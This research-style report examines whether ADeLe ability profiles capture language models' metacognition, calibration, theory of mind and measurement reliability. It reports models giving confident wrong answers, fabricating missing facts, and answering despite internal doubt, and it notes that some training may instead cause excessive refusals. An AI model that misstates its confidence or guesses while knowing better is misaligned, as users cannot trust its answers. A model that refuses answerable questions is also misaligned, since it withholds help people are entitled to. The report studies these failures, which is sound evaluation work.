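An ability level reflects whether a model's answers are correct, not how it reached them. On the mind modelling scale, a model that recognises a famous puzzle gets the same credit as one that works out what each character saw.

A model's metacognition score may not depend on how well it signals which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose models A and B each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions rated high for calibrating knowns and unknowns. Model A states 95% confidence in every answer. Model B states 95% confidence in its 70 correct answers and 20% in its 30 wrong ones. Both have the same ability level, but only B's confidence would help a user decide which answers to check. B's ability level would also be the same if it had declined to answer those 30 questions.

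Direct tests therefore have to measure whether a model declines to answer when it should, whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and how often it guesses.

### Declining unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions leave out information needed to answer them. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, for example, a good response would ask for the dog's weight. Other questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training. The researchers made three of the mathematics and science sets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

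One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. This removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between ADeLe's models. The reasoning models were 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should. They were worse even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate on answerable questions.

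More reasoning didn't consistently help models decline unanswerable problems. Raising s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning increased its accuracy, but the model declined unanswerable problems no more often on one mathematics set and less often on another. Results for different effort settings of o1 were mixed. Model size also made little difference among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

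These results seem to contradict those of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who found the distilled Llama 70B more cautious than the ordinary one. The test format may explain the difference, since their scenarios listed a cautious response among three options and most AbstentionBench questions don't list one. A model may pick a cautious response from a list but not produce one unprompted. A simple instruction describing when not to answer also made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often.

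The reasoning models often detected the problem, too, and their chains of thought expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. So the weakness is at least partly a failure to act on doubt, which an ability scale based on correct answers can't show.

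### Why training can encourage guessing

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and anything else 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. The average reward for guessing is always at least as high as for declining to answer, however small the chance of being right.

Shi, Zhao and Song measured the effect in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, 2025). They trained the models on competition mathematics and told them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and only 8% after. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, but the altered version omits that the list starts at 1. A trained model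 assumed there were 18 integers and confidently answered 37.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The same Qwen model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems after this training, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. A 1.5B mathematics model barely changed at this ratio and learned to decline only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

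Training on mathematics also raised the Qwen model's rate of declining unanswerable factual questions from 9% to 99%. Some of this improvement could be excessive caution, because a model that declined every factual question would score 100%, and the only answerable questions Shi and colleagues used were in mathematics.

### Stated confidence

Another way to test metacognition is to ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that always states 100% confidence but is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.40.

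Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons. One of the reasoning models was the 32B distilled Qwen model that Zhou and colleagues profiled. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, its calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model. The two models' accuracies were almost the same, 72.7% and 71.8%, so the better calibration wasn't just a result of answering more questions correctly.

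The published results probably contain an error, because two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking switched on, have identical figures in every column. The conclusion doesn't depend on these figures, because the reasoning models would still be ahead in 27 of 30 comparisons if one of the two were left out.

This is a real metacognitive gain, but ADeLe's calibration scale doesn't measure it. Some of the gain also depended on prompting, because the distilled Qwen model rarely assessed its own confidence unless the researchers made it do so. Even then, it seldom reported confidence below 55%.

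Reinforcement learning can also make calibration worse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They rewarded one copy only for correct answers and another for both correct answers and accurate confidence. The other tasks in the table are six sets of questions on facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

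| Reward in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After the model was trained only for correct answers, its calibration error almost exactly matched its share of wrong answers, at 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. We would expect this if it claimed near certainty every time. Its calibration improved on HotpotQA because it got more answers right, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

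The other reward scores a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence loses 0.81, while one stated with 10% confidence loses 0.01. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, which gives an average reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

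In practice, training for accuracy and calibration together may be harder than the calculation above suggests. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two goals can push the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Training for each goal separately greatly reduced overconfidence, while accuracy in mathematics and code stayed about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. The calculation describes the best possible result of training, so it doesn't rule out conflicts during training.

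Together, these experiments suggest that long reasoning can improve calibration but rewarding only correct answers can undo the benefit. We can't infer a model's calibration just from knowing that it is a reasoning model.

### Picking out relevant information

The HotpotQA experiment also comes close to testing whether a model can identify relevant information. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and Damani and colleagues varied how many of them (two, one or none) contained the needed facts. Accuracy rose by 23 points with training, though part of the gain may come from learning to phrase answers as the grading program expected. Because the model had practised on this same task, the result shows that training can improve performance on this kind of task but doesn't show whether practice in mathematics would.

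When Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the context of mathematics and science problems, the reasoning models often made up the missing facts. These direct tests show that the ADeLe gain in identifying relevant information doesn't extend to noticing when such information is missing. The gain may well be real for information included in the problem, but the tests neither confirm nor contradict that.

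### Guessing on hard factual questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 expert-level questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, has 3,000 questions and scores accuracy and guessing separately.

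Guessing is measured by the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than partly correctly or not at all, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. For example, if a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 300 wrong, gives 50 partly correct answers and declines to answer 250, its hallucination rate is 300 out of 600, or 50%.

Rates differed widely among some of the strongest models in late 2026. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, which may explain some of the difference.

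They are unlikely to explain all of it. If greater capability were enough to reduce guessing, models this strong should all have had low rates. More likely, the rate depends heavily on whether a developer trains its models to decline when unsure. The models' similar curves on ADeLe's calibration scale don't mean that they guess equally often.

But a low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right. The table shows 2025 results for four models. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out partly correct answers.

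| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Correct, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed far less than GPT-5 did, yet the answers it gave were right about equally often. It knew fewer of the facts, so declining to answer probably helped it match GPT-5's accuracy on the questions it did answer. Someone who saw only the hallucination rates might mistakenly trust its answers much more than GPT-5's, because a model can lower its rate by declining more questions, down to zero if it declines them all.

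Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones answered clearly more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a small model from Nvidia, scored higher than some larger models on an index that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. The accuracy result supports the finding that knowledge depends on size, and the other results agree with AbstentionBench's finding that a larger model isn't necessarily better at recognising when not to answer.

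### False beliefs and true beliefs

A false-belief question, such as the Sally-Anne task, tests whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. In the true-belief version, Sally sees Anne move the marble from the basket where Sally left it to the box, so Sally will look in the box. Researchers need both kinds of question, because a model that always named the original place would get every false-belief question right without keeping track of what anyone saw.

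*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces Kim and colleagues' earlier results for both kinds of question. Theory of mind is another name for mind modelling. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of stories similar to the Sally-Anne task.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
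| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o1-mini | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |

On average across false and true beliefs, o1 scored only 8 to 14 points higher than GPT-4o. It was almost perfect on false beliefs, where GPT-4o did poorly, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on true beliefs. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort increased its false-belief score by 37 points and lowered its true-belief score by the same amount. The extra reasoning seems to have made o3-mini more inclined to treat characters as mistaken, but no better at telling when they were.

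This could also affect the ADeLe results, because Zhou and colleagues count the Sally-Anne task as demanding a lot of mind modelling. If most of the other demanding questions also involve false beliefs, a model that tends to assume characters are mistaken would get too high an ability level.

De Haan and colleagues found a similar mistake in their own tests. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. Anyone returning to the room would see the flower immediately. With reasoning switched on, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. None of the five model versions solved this story. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the scene, but the true-belief results suggest that the models may also have learned a familiar pattern too well.

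Reasoning did help Claude with other unusual versions of familiar stories. Its average score across all the altered stories was 0.71 with reasoning and 0.50 without, while it got the standard Sally-Anne stories completely right either way. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at social reasoning they could already do, which is close to what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. The study used only a few stories, though, and people scored the answers by hand.

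Two other tests provide stronger evidence of a gain for o1, but not for reasoning models in general. On FANToM, a model must correctly answer every question about who knows what in a conversation. GPT-4o did this for 11.1% of the conversations and o1 for 28% to 38%, depending on reasoning effort. On MMToM-QA, which covers the beliefs and goals of people at home, o1 scored about 76% and GPT-4o 56.5%. But o1-mini scored about the same as GPT-4o on both tests, and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than GPT-4o on FANToM and lower on MMToM-QA.

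### When more reasoning makes social answers worse

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models on three tests. HiToM contains stories with deception and beliefs about other people's beliefs, up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations between characters, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. Each cell of the table gives the ordinary model's score, then the reasoning model's.

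| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |

The reasoning models were ahead in every pair on ToMBench and behind in every pair on ToMATO. On HiToM, they were ahead in half the pairs and behind in the other half. Whether reasoning training appears to improve or harm social reasoning therefore depends on the test.

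Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation often leads models away from a correct answer. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. R1's wrong answers were mostly around 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, much longer than its correct ones.

Part of this may be due to the limit on output length, which the researchers set at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed one. English text has roughly four characters per token, so the limit falls at about 8,000 characters, close to where R1's errors cluster. Many of those errors could be unfinished answers. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That could mean that further reasoning was harmful, or just that stopping it ensured an answer.

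Scores also depend on whether the questions list the possible answers. Without the list, Qwen3-8B scored 62.9% on HiToM with reasoning and 51.0% without reasoning, which reverses the result in the table. R1's score also rose, from 54.9% to 69.1%. When the options were listed, much of the models' reasoning had apparently gone into looking for ways to justify them.

Ordinary models can also gain from a short chain of thought. When Gong and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step, its HiToM score rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, well above R1's. The ordinary models in the ADeLe comparison were also told to reason this way, so the higher score is the closer match to that comparison. It makes reasoning models' advantage in mind modelling look less general.

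The 7B distilled Qwen model, which showed a gain in mind modelling on ADeLe, scored only 35.3% on HiToM, 49.0% on ToMATO and 55.9% on ToMBench, well below Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. Qwen3 is a newer generation, so this comparison doesn't show whether distillation made the model worse. That would require testing the model it was built from.

Sometimes reasoning makes almost no difference. *OmniToM* (2026) asked models to list and label characters' beliefs in 21 stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 92.9% of the beliefs correctly with reasoning and 93.0% without. GPT-5 scored 92.0% at low reasoning effort and 92.5% at medium. These labelling scores left little room for improvement, but reasoning didn't help Gemini list the beliefs either. On a measure that penalises both missed and invented beliefs, it scored 64.6 with reasoning and 65.3 without.

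## How much of a shift could the measurement itself produce?

The way Zhou and colleagues calculate ability levels can make the difference between two models look larger or smaller than it is, but it probably can't explain all of the main findings. Ability levels above 5 are the least reliable, because they come from extending a curve past the hardest questions. The gain in mind modelling depends on very few questions, and part of the gain in identifying relevant information may be a gain in logic instead. The knowledge gap between small reasoning models and very large ordinary ones is the hardest finding to attribute to the measurement. The comparisons are also uncertain because the models were trained differently and a scale may not measure its intended ability at all.

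### Few questions at the top level

Each scale uses only its dominant slices of ADeLe, and some of these contain almost no questions. The question counts in the table come from the characteristic curves in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026), an overview by the team that built the test. The last column uses data from the supplement by Zhou and colleagues and gives the average width, across the 15 models, of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate at level 5. A wider interval means the success rate is less certain.

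| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Interval width at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 8 | 44 | 634 | 762 | 23 | 6.8 points |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | 0 | 53 | 138 | 139 | 13 | 17.4 points |
| Verbal expression | 70 | 19 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 13.8 points |
| Quantitative reasoning | 84 | 633 | 647 | 546 | 51 | 6.3 points |
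| Logical reasoning | 80 | 99 | 906 | 1,864 | 337 | 2.6 points |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | 57 | 663 | 2,366 | 699 | 2.4 points |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 4 | 229 | 1,260 | 4,140 | 1,390 | 2.1 points |

Some of these intervals look far too narrow. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 23 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 8 points, which gives an interval about 33 points wide instead of 6.8. The interval for verbal expression is 14 points wide, but it is based on one question, which can't determine a success rate that precisely. The intervals may describe the fitted curve, which also uses the other levels, but the supplement doesn't explain how the researchers calculated them.

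Zhou and colleagues reply that the intervals matter little, because they fit each curve to all the levels at once. They also give less weight to any level with fewer than 100 questions. The curve for identifying relevant information therefore depends mostly on levels 3 and 4. This reduces the effect of a lucky result at level 5, but the curve's height at level 5 and beyond then depends mainly on results from easier questions.

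Chance is a much smaller problem at level 4. With 762 questions, the standard error of a model's success rate is at most 1.8 points, so a clear lead for reasoning models in identifying relevant information at that level can't be luck. With 139 questions on mind modelling, the standard error can reach 4.2 points, and a 10-point difference between two models could still be partly luck. In a footnote to the preprint, Zhou and colleagues urge caution about mind modelling because they had only about 300 questions.

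Several reasoning models show the same gain, but they all answered the same 13 questions at level 5, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. If those questions happen to suit models that write long solutions, every reasoning model benefits.

### Ability levels above 5

Suppose a model answers 85% of the questions at level 4 and 80% at level 5. Its ability level is the level at which it would succeed half the time, so we have to extend the curve past the last data point. On the S-shaped curve used here, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount with each level. It is 1.73 at level 4 and 1.39 at level 5, a drop of about 0.35. At that rate, it takes about four more levels to reach zero, which means even odds, so the ability level is about 9.0.

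If the model instead answers 75% of questions correctly at level 5, the logarithm of the odds drops by 0.64 per level and reaches zero at about level 6.7. With 23 questions, the difference between 75% and 80% is roughly one question, so one lucky answer could add more than two levels to the estimate.

Zhou and colleagues limit this effect with an anchor, an imaginary data point that sets success to zero at level 20 and has half the total weight in the fit. The table shows the same calculation with an anchor, using a least-squares fit that weights levels 4 and 5 equally. The last column shows the result with the anchor at level 10 instead.

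| Success at level 4 | Success at level 5 | Ability level, no anchor | Anchor at level 20 | Anchor at level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 85% | 80% | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| 85% | 85% | None | 8.8 | 6.4 |

The anchor at level 20 hardly affects the first model, because its curve is already close to zero by then. It lowers the second model's result from 9.0 to 8.1, so the one-question difference now changes the result by 1.4 levels instead of 2.3. Some anchor is necessary for the third model, because its success rate doesn't fall between levels 4 and 5 and its curve would otherwise never reach 50%.

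An anchor at level 10 would nearly remove the differences between the three models. Zhou and colleagues argue that level 20 is a plausible anchor given what the levels mean. On the volume scale it is, because level 20 would begin at nearly two trillion years of work. But level 10 would begin at about 190 years, which is also far more work than any current model can do. ADeLe has no questions above level 5 that could show which anchor is better.

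The real fits are steadier than this example because they also use levels 1 to 3, where strong models rarely fail, and give less weight to a level with only 23 questions. Even so, the evidence that reasoning models answer more of the hard questions correctly is much stronger than the evidence for how many levels ahead they are. Estimates of that lead are even less reliable for newer models, since at least one of them is above level 5 in every group of abilities.

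Not all later test sets have harder questions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses a different set of abilities, and none of its questions reaches level 5 on any ability. Every question requires language, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. The study tests whether its method can estimate such abilities correctly with a recovery analysis, in which researchers simulate answers from models with known abilities and check whether the method recovers those abilities. The same analysis would help show how far to trust ADeLe's levels above 5.

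### When one weakness lowers another score

Dominant slices can count a failure against the wrong ability, as may have happened with the distilled 14B model's logic score. In an example from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a question is at level 4 for knowledge of formal sciences and level 3 for natural sciences. A model with an ability level of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail because it doesn't know the natural science. The failure lowers its formal sciences score but not its natural sciences score, because the natural sciences slices exclude the question.

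This error usually flattens a profile by pulling scores for strong abilities down towards those for weak ones, so it can't easily explain why small reasoning models combine strong logic with weak knowledge. For example, a model that knows the physics in a question but makes a mistake in the derivation gets a lower score for physics knowledge. If reasoning training then teaches it to avoid such mistakes, it will seem to have learned more physics.

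The measurement could, however, create a false gain in identifying relevant information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the level-4 questions on this scale also require level 4 in logic, and the other 20% require hardly any logic. Suppose also that an ordinary model and a reasoning model both find the relevant information 90% of the time. On the questions that require logic, the ordinary model gets the logic right 50% of the time and the reasoning model 90%.

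The ordinary model then answers 54% of the questions correctly and the reasoning model 83%. The reasoning model appears much better at finding relevant information, although the two are equally good at it. Having 762 questions doesn't prevent this error, because more questions of the same kind would lead to the same wrong conclusion.

Slicing offers no protection at level 5, because no other demand can be higher than 5. A question at level 5 for mind modelling counts towards that scale even if it is also at level 5 for everything else. One such question describes a celebrity facing rumours. If the celebrity stays silent, the public will believe the rumours, and if the celebrity denies them, they will spread faster. The model has to choose which of four statements must be true. Both GPT-4o and the human raters rated this question level 5 for mind modelling, but a model could solve it by ordinary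 deduction.

Another result casts doubt on the mind modelling scale. Zhou and colleagues checked how well each rating predicts success within its own dominant slices. Higher demand went with lower success on every scale except spatio-physical reasoning, and on 14 scales the correlation was stronger than 0.25. The correlation was weak for mind modelling, everyday knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences. They attribute this to the benchmarks, which contain few questions that demand much of these abilities. They may be right, but we can still infer little about a question's difficulty from its mind modelling level.

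One ability can also make up for another. In another of the Policy Lab's examples, a model is asked to read several documents and calculate the distance between two villages. A model that has memorised the distance can answer without the attention and quantitative reasoning the question seems to require. Larger models store more facts, so shortcuts like this could make their reasoning seem to improve with size.

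Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how ADeLe's questions combine demands and works less well when they combine many. Questions that require only one ability would be ideal, but they are very rare. Covering every combination of six levels on 19 scales would take about 600 trillion questions. A smaller step would be to write a few hundred questions that require a lot of one ability and little logic, then see whether reasoning models keep their lead.

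### Familiar questions and lucky guesses

A model may answer a question correctly because it saw that question in training. Zhou and colleagues chose their benchmarks mostly from 2024 conference papers, so developers of the newer models had more opportunity to include the questions in their training data, deliberately or not. The experiments with random strings showed that larger models can also memorise more text.

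Memorisation could exaggerate the effect of size on both logic and knowledge, since a model can memorise the answer to a puzzle as easily as a historical date. It therefore explains abilities rising together better than it explains knowledge rising more than the rest. It could also exaggerate the gain from reasoning training if that training included mathematics problems similar to those in the test.

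The atypicality scale is meant to detect such problems, but it measures them indirectly. GPT-4o rates how likely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, without searching any model's training data. A more direct test would compare models only on questions written after their training ended.

Zhou and colleagues think memorisation and guessing matter a good deal. Their programs for predicting which questions a model gets right ranked a success above a failure 74% of the time on average using only the ratings for atypicality, volume and unguessability, and 84% of the time using all 19 ratings. Much of the difference between successes and failures is therefore associated with features other than the abilities in the profile.

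The 74% doesn't show how much memorisation contributes, because volume and guessing could account for most of it. When the researchers removed the same three ratings and kept the other 16, accuracy fell only to 83%. Hard questions also tend to be long and unusual, so the ratings contain much of the same information.

Guessing affects some scales more than others. The curves don't account for it, although a model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose one model can solve 40% of the questions on a scale and another can solve 80%, and both guess when they can't. They score 40% and 80% if the questions are open-ended, but 55% and 85% if each question has four options, so the difference shrinks from 40 points to 30.

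If the knowledge questions are more often multiple choice than the mathematics questions, guessing will shrink the measured differences in knowledge more than those in mathematics. This could explain some of the contrast between a large reasoning gain and a small knowledge gain. But guessing can't reverse which model is ahead, so it doesn't explain why small reasoning models trail larger ones in knowledge.

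### Ratings made by a language model

The demand levels may be wrong, since GPT-4o assigned them. But GPT-4o agreed with the human raters' final ratings (0.86 on the rWG index) slightly more than the five raters agreed with each other before discussing their ratings (0.83 on average). By this measure, GPT-4o was at least as consistent as an additional human rater would have been.

Zhou and colleagues also tried two other models as raters. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human ratings at 0.83, and those of the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B at 0.74. Agreement was lowest for both models on knowledge of formal sciences, at 0.67 and 0.54. Predictions of success were almost as good with DeepSeek-V3's ratings as with GPT-4o's.

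In another check, the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. Agreement between the old and new ratings averaged 0.92, but it was only 0.74 for everyday knowledge and 0.85 for mind modelling. On these two scales, the order of the options noticeably affected the ratings, even though it shouldn't matter.

Across 900 ratings, Zhou and colleagues found several where GPT-4o's rating was at least two levels higher than the human raters', but none where it was at least two levels lower. For example, people rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 0 for knowledge of applied sciences. GPT-4o rated it at level 4, so a model that answers it correctly gets credit for a level-4 success.

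Capable models nearly always get easy questions right, so easy questions mistakenly given high ratings flatten the characteristic curve at the high levels. The curve then reaches 50% at a higher level, which raises the model's ability level. With only 13 or 23 questions at level 5, two or three misrated questions could matter a lot. Rating errors can change how many levels apart two models seem to be, or which abilities seem to improve most. But because every model answered the same questions with the same ratings, these errors can't by themselves make one model answer more questions correctly than another.

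GPT-4o is a partial exception because it was both the rater and one of the 15 models tested. If it overrated the questions it found hard, the ratings would seem to explain its failures better than they do. The researchers found little sign of this. Across the 18 scales, the correlation between its rating errors and its failures averaged −0.06, although the figures for individual scales, each based on 50 questions, ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. GPT-4o's results also remained the easiest to predict when DeepSeek-V3 supplied the ratings.

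### Formats that penalise small models

A small model may have an ability but fail to show it because the test is awkward. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed this idea from research on children, who often fail a task because they don't understand the question. They tested 13 models that had received no instruction training, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from five families including Llama-2 and Pythia.

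The researchers tested each ability in an easier and a more demanding format.

| Ability | Easier format | More demanding format | Did the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Trick problems with a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Write the answer | Not significantly |
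| Predicting the last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability directly | Ask which word comes next | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct | Yes (p = 0.046) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if size made no difference to the gap. For the digit patterns, trick problems and grammar, Hu and Frank measured the gap as a ratio of odds. Suppose a small model scores 60% in the easier format and 20% in the harder one, while a large model scores 85% and 70%. The harder format divides the small model's odds of a correct answer by 6 and the large model's by about 2.4. Someone who used only the harder format would greatly overestimate how much the ability grows with size.

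The pattern didn't hold for the Pythia family, where the gap between writing an answer and choosing one stayed about the same at every size, possibly because these models had trained on much less text. On the trick problems, larger models did no better overall because they strongly preferred the tempting answer.

Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. The model showed both abilities earlier in training on the easier formats than on the harder ones. Its size never changed, so size can't be the only thing that helps a model handle harder formats.

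This result is now old, and it comes from models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The LLaMA and distilled Qwen models in the size comparison had such training or had learned from worked answers, so the format probably handicaps them less. But it still matters. In the tests by Gong and colleagues, removing the list of possible answers was enough to reverse the effect of reasoning on Qwen3-8B's HiToM performance.

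ADeLe's curves show signs of a similar problem. The curves of weak models start well below 100% even at demand level 0, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to difficulty following instructions. Suppose a small model and a large one both have true levels of 4 in knowledge and 3 in logic, but the small one mishandles a quarter of all questions because of their format. Its success rate falls by a quarter at every demand level. This lowers the area under each curve by a quarter too, so its measured levels are about 3 in knowledge and 2.25 in logic.

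Comparing the two models would suggest that both abilities rise with size, and that knowledge rises slightly more, even though the models do not differ in either. This effect could explain part of the general improvement from LLaMA 1B to the larger LLaMA models, but it does not explain the results of the distilled Qwen models well. A model that has trouble with the format should do badly on both logic and knowledge, but these models do well on logic and lag in knowledge.

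## Does a profile say more than a single overall score?

A single overall score captures most of the differences among models of widely varying strength, because stronger models are usually better at nearly everything. A profile adds most when two models have similar overall scores but different strengths. Researchers looking for the abilities behind test scores have found between one and three, depending on which models and tests they included. Using several ratings for each question predicts a model's successes better than using one, but this mainly shows that questions can be hard in different ways.

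### The case for one number

If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at law and coding, one number could replace a long profile with little loss of information. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that they put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, were only slightly more correlated (0.79) than benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

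The choice of models explains part of this agreement. If a sample includes both GPT-2 from 2019 and a leading model from 2025, the newer model will be ahead on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from many years tend to correlate more strongly for this reason.

### What factor analysis has found

Factor analysis is a way to explain many correlated test scores with a few unobserved quantities, called factors. It treats each score as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error specific to that test. If models' scores in algebra, geometry, history and law all rise and fall together, one factor is enough. If algebra is correlated with geometry and history with law, but the two pairs vary independently, two factors are necessary. Researchers name each factor after the tests with the largest weights on it. Principal component analysis is similar but leaves out the error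 term, and its factors are called components. Both methods show what share of the variance each factor or component accounts for, where variance measures how much scores differ between models.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling (predicting how ordinary text continues) for 31%, and reasoning for 17%. Instruction-trained models tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, which a single score would hide. Knowledge did not form a separate factor, and a test of factual recall counted mostly towards comprehension. Comprehension also had the strongest correlation with model size, 0.70 compared with 0.51 for reasoning, but the difference could be due to chance in such a small sample. The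 three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

The first version of Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found only one factor, which accounted for 85% of the variance among 1,232 models. The journal version removed near-duplicates, leaving 591 models, and used 12 tests. It found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance and a smaller factor for specialised knowledge, reading and writing.

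Most of these models were released before reasoning training was common, but newer data also contain a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham found a general component that accounted for about half of the variance. A second component separated models that do well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that do well on vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, and GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o were at the other. Burnham doesn't report what percentage of the variance this component explains, and he calls it borderline significant because random data would produce one almost as large.

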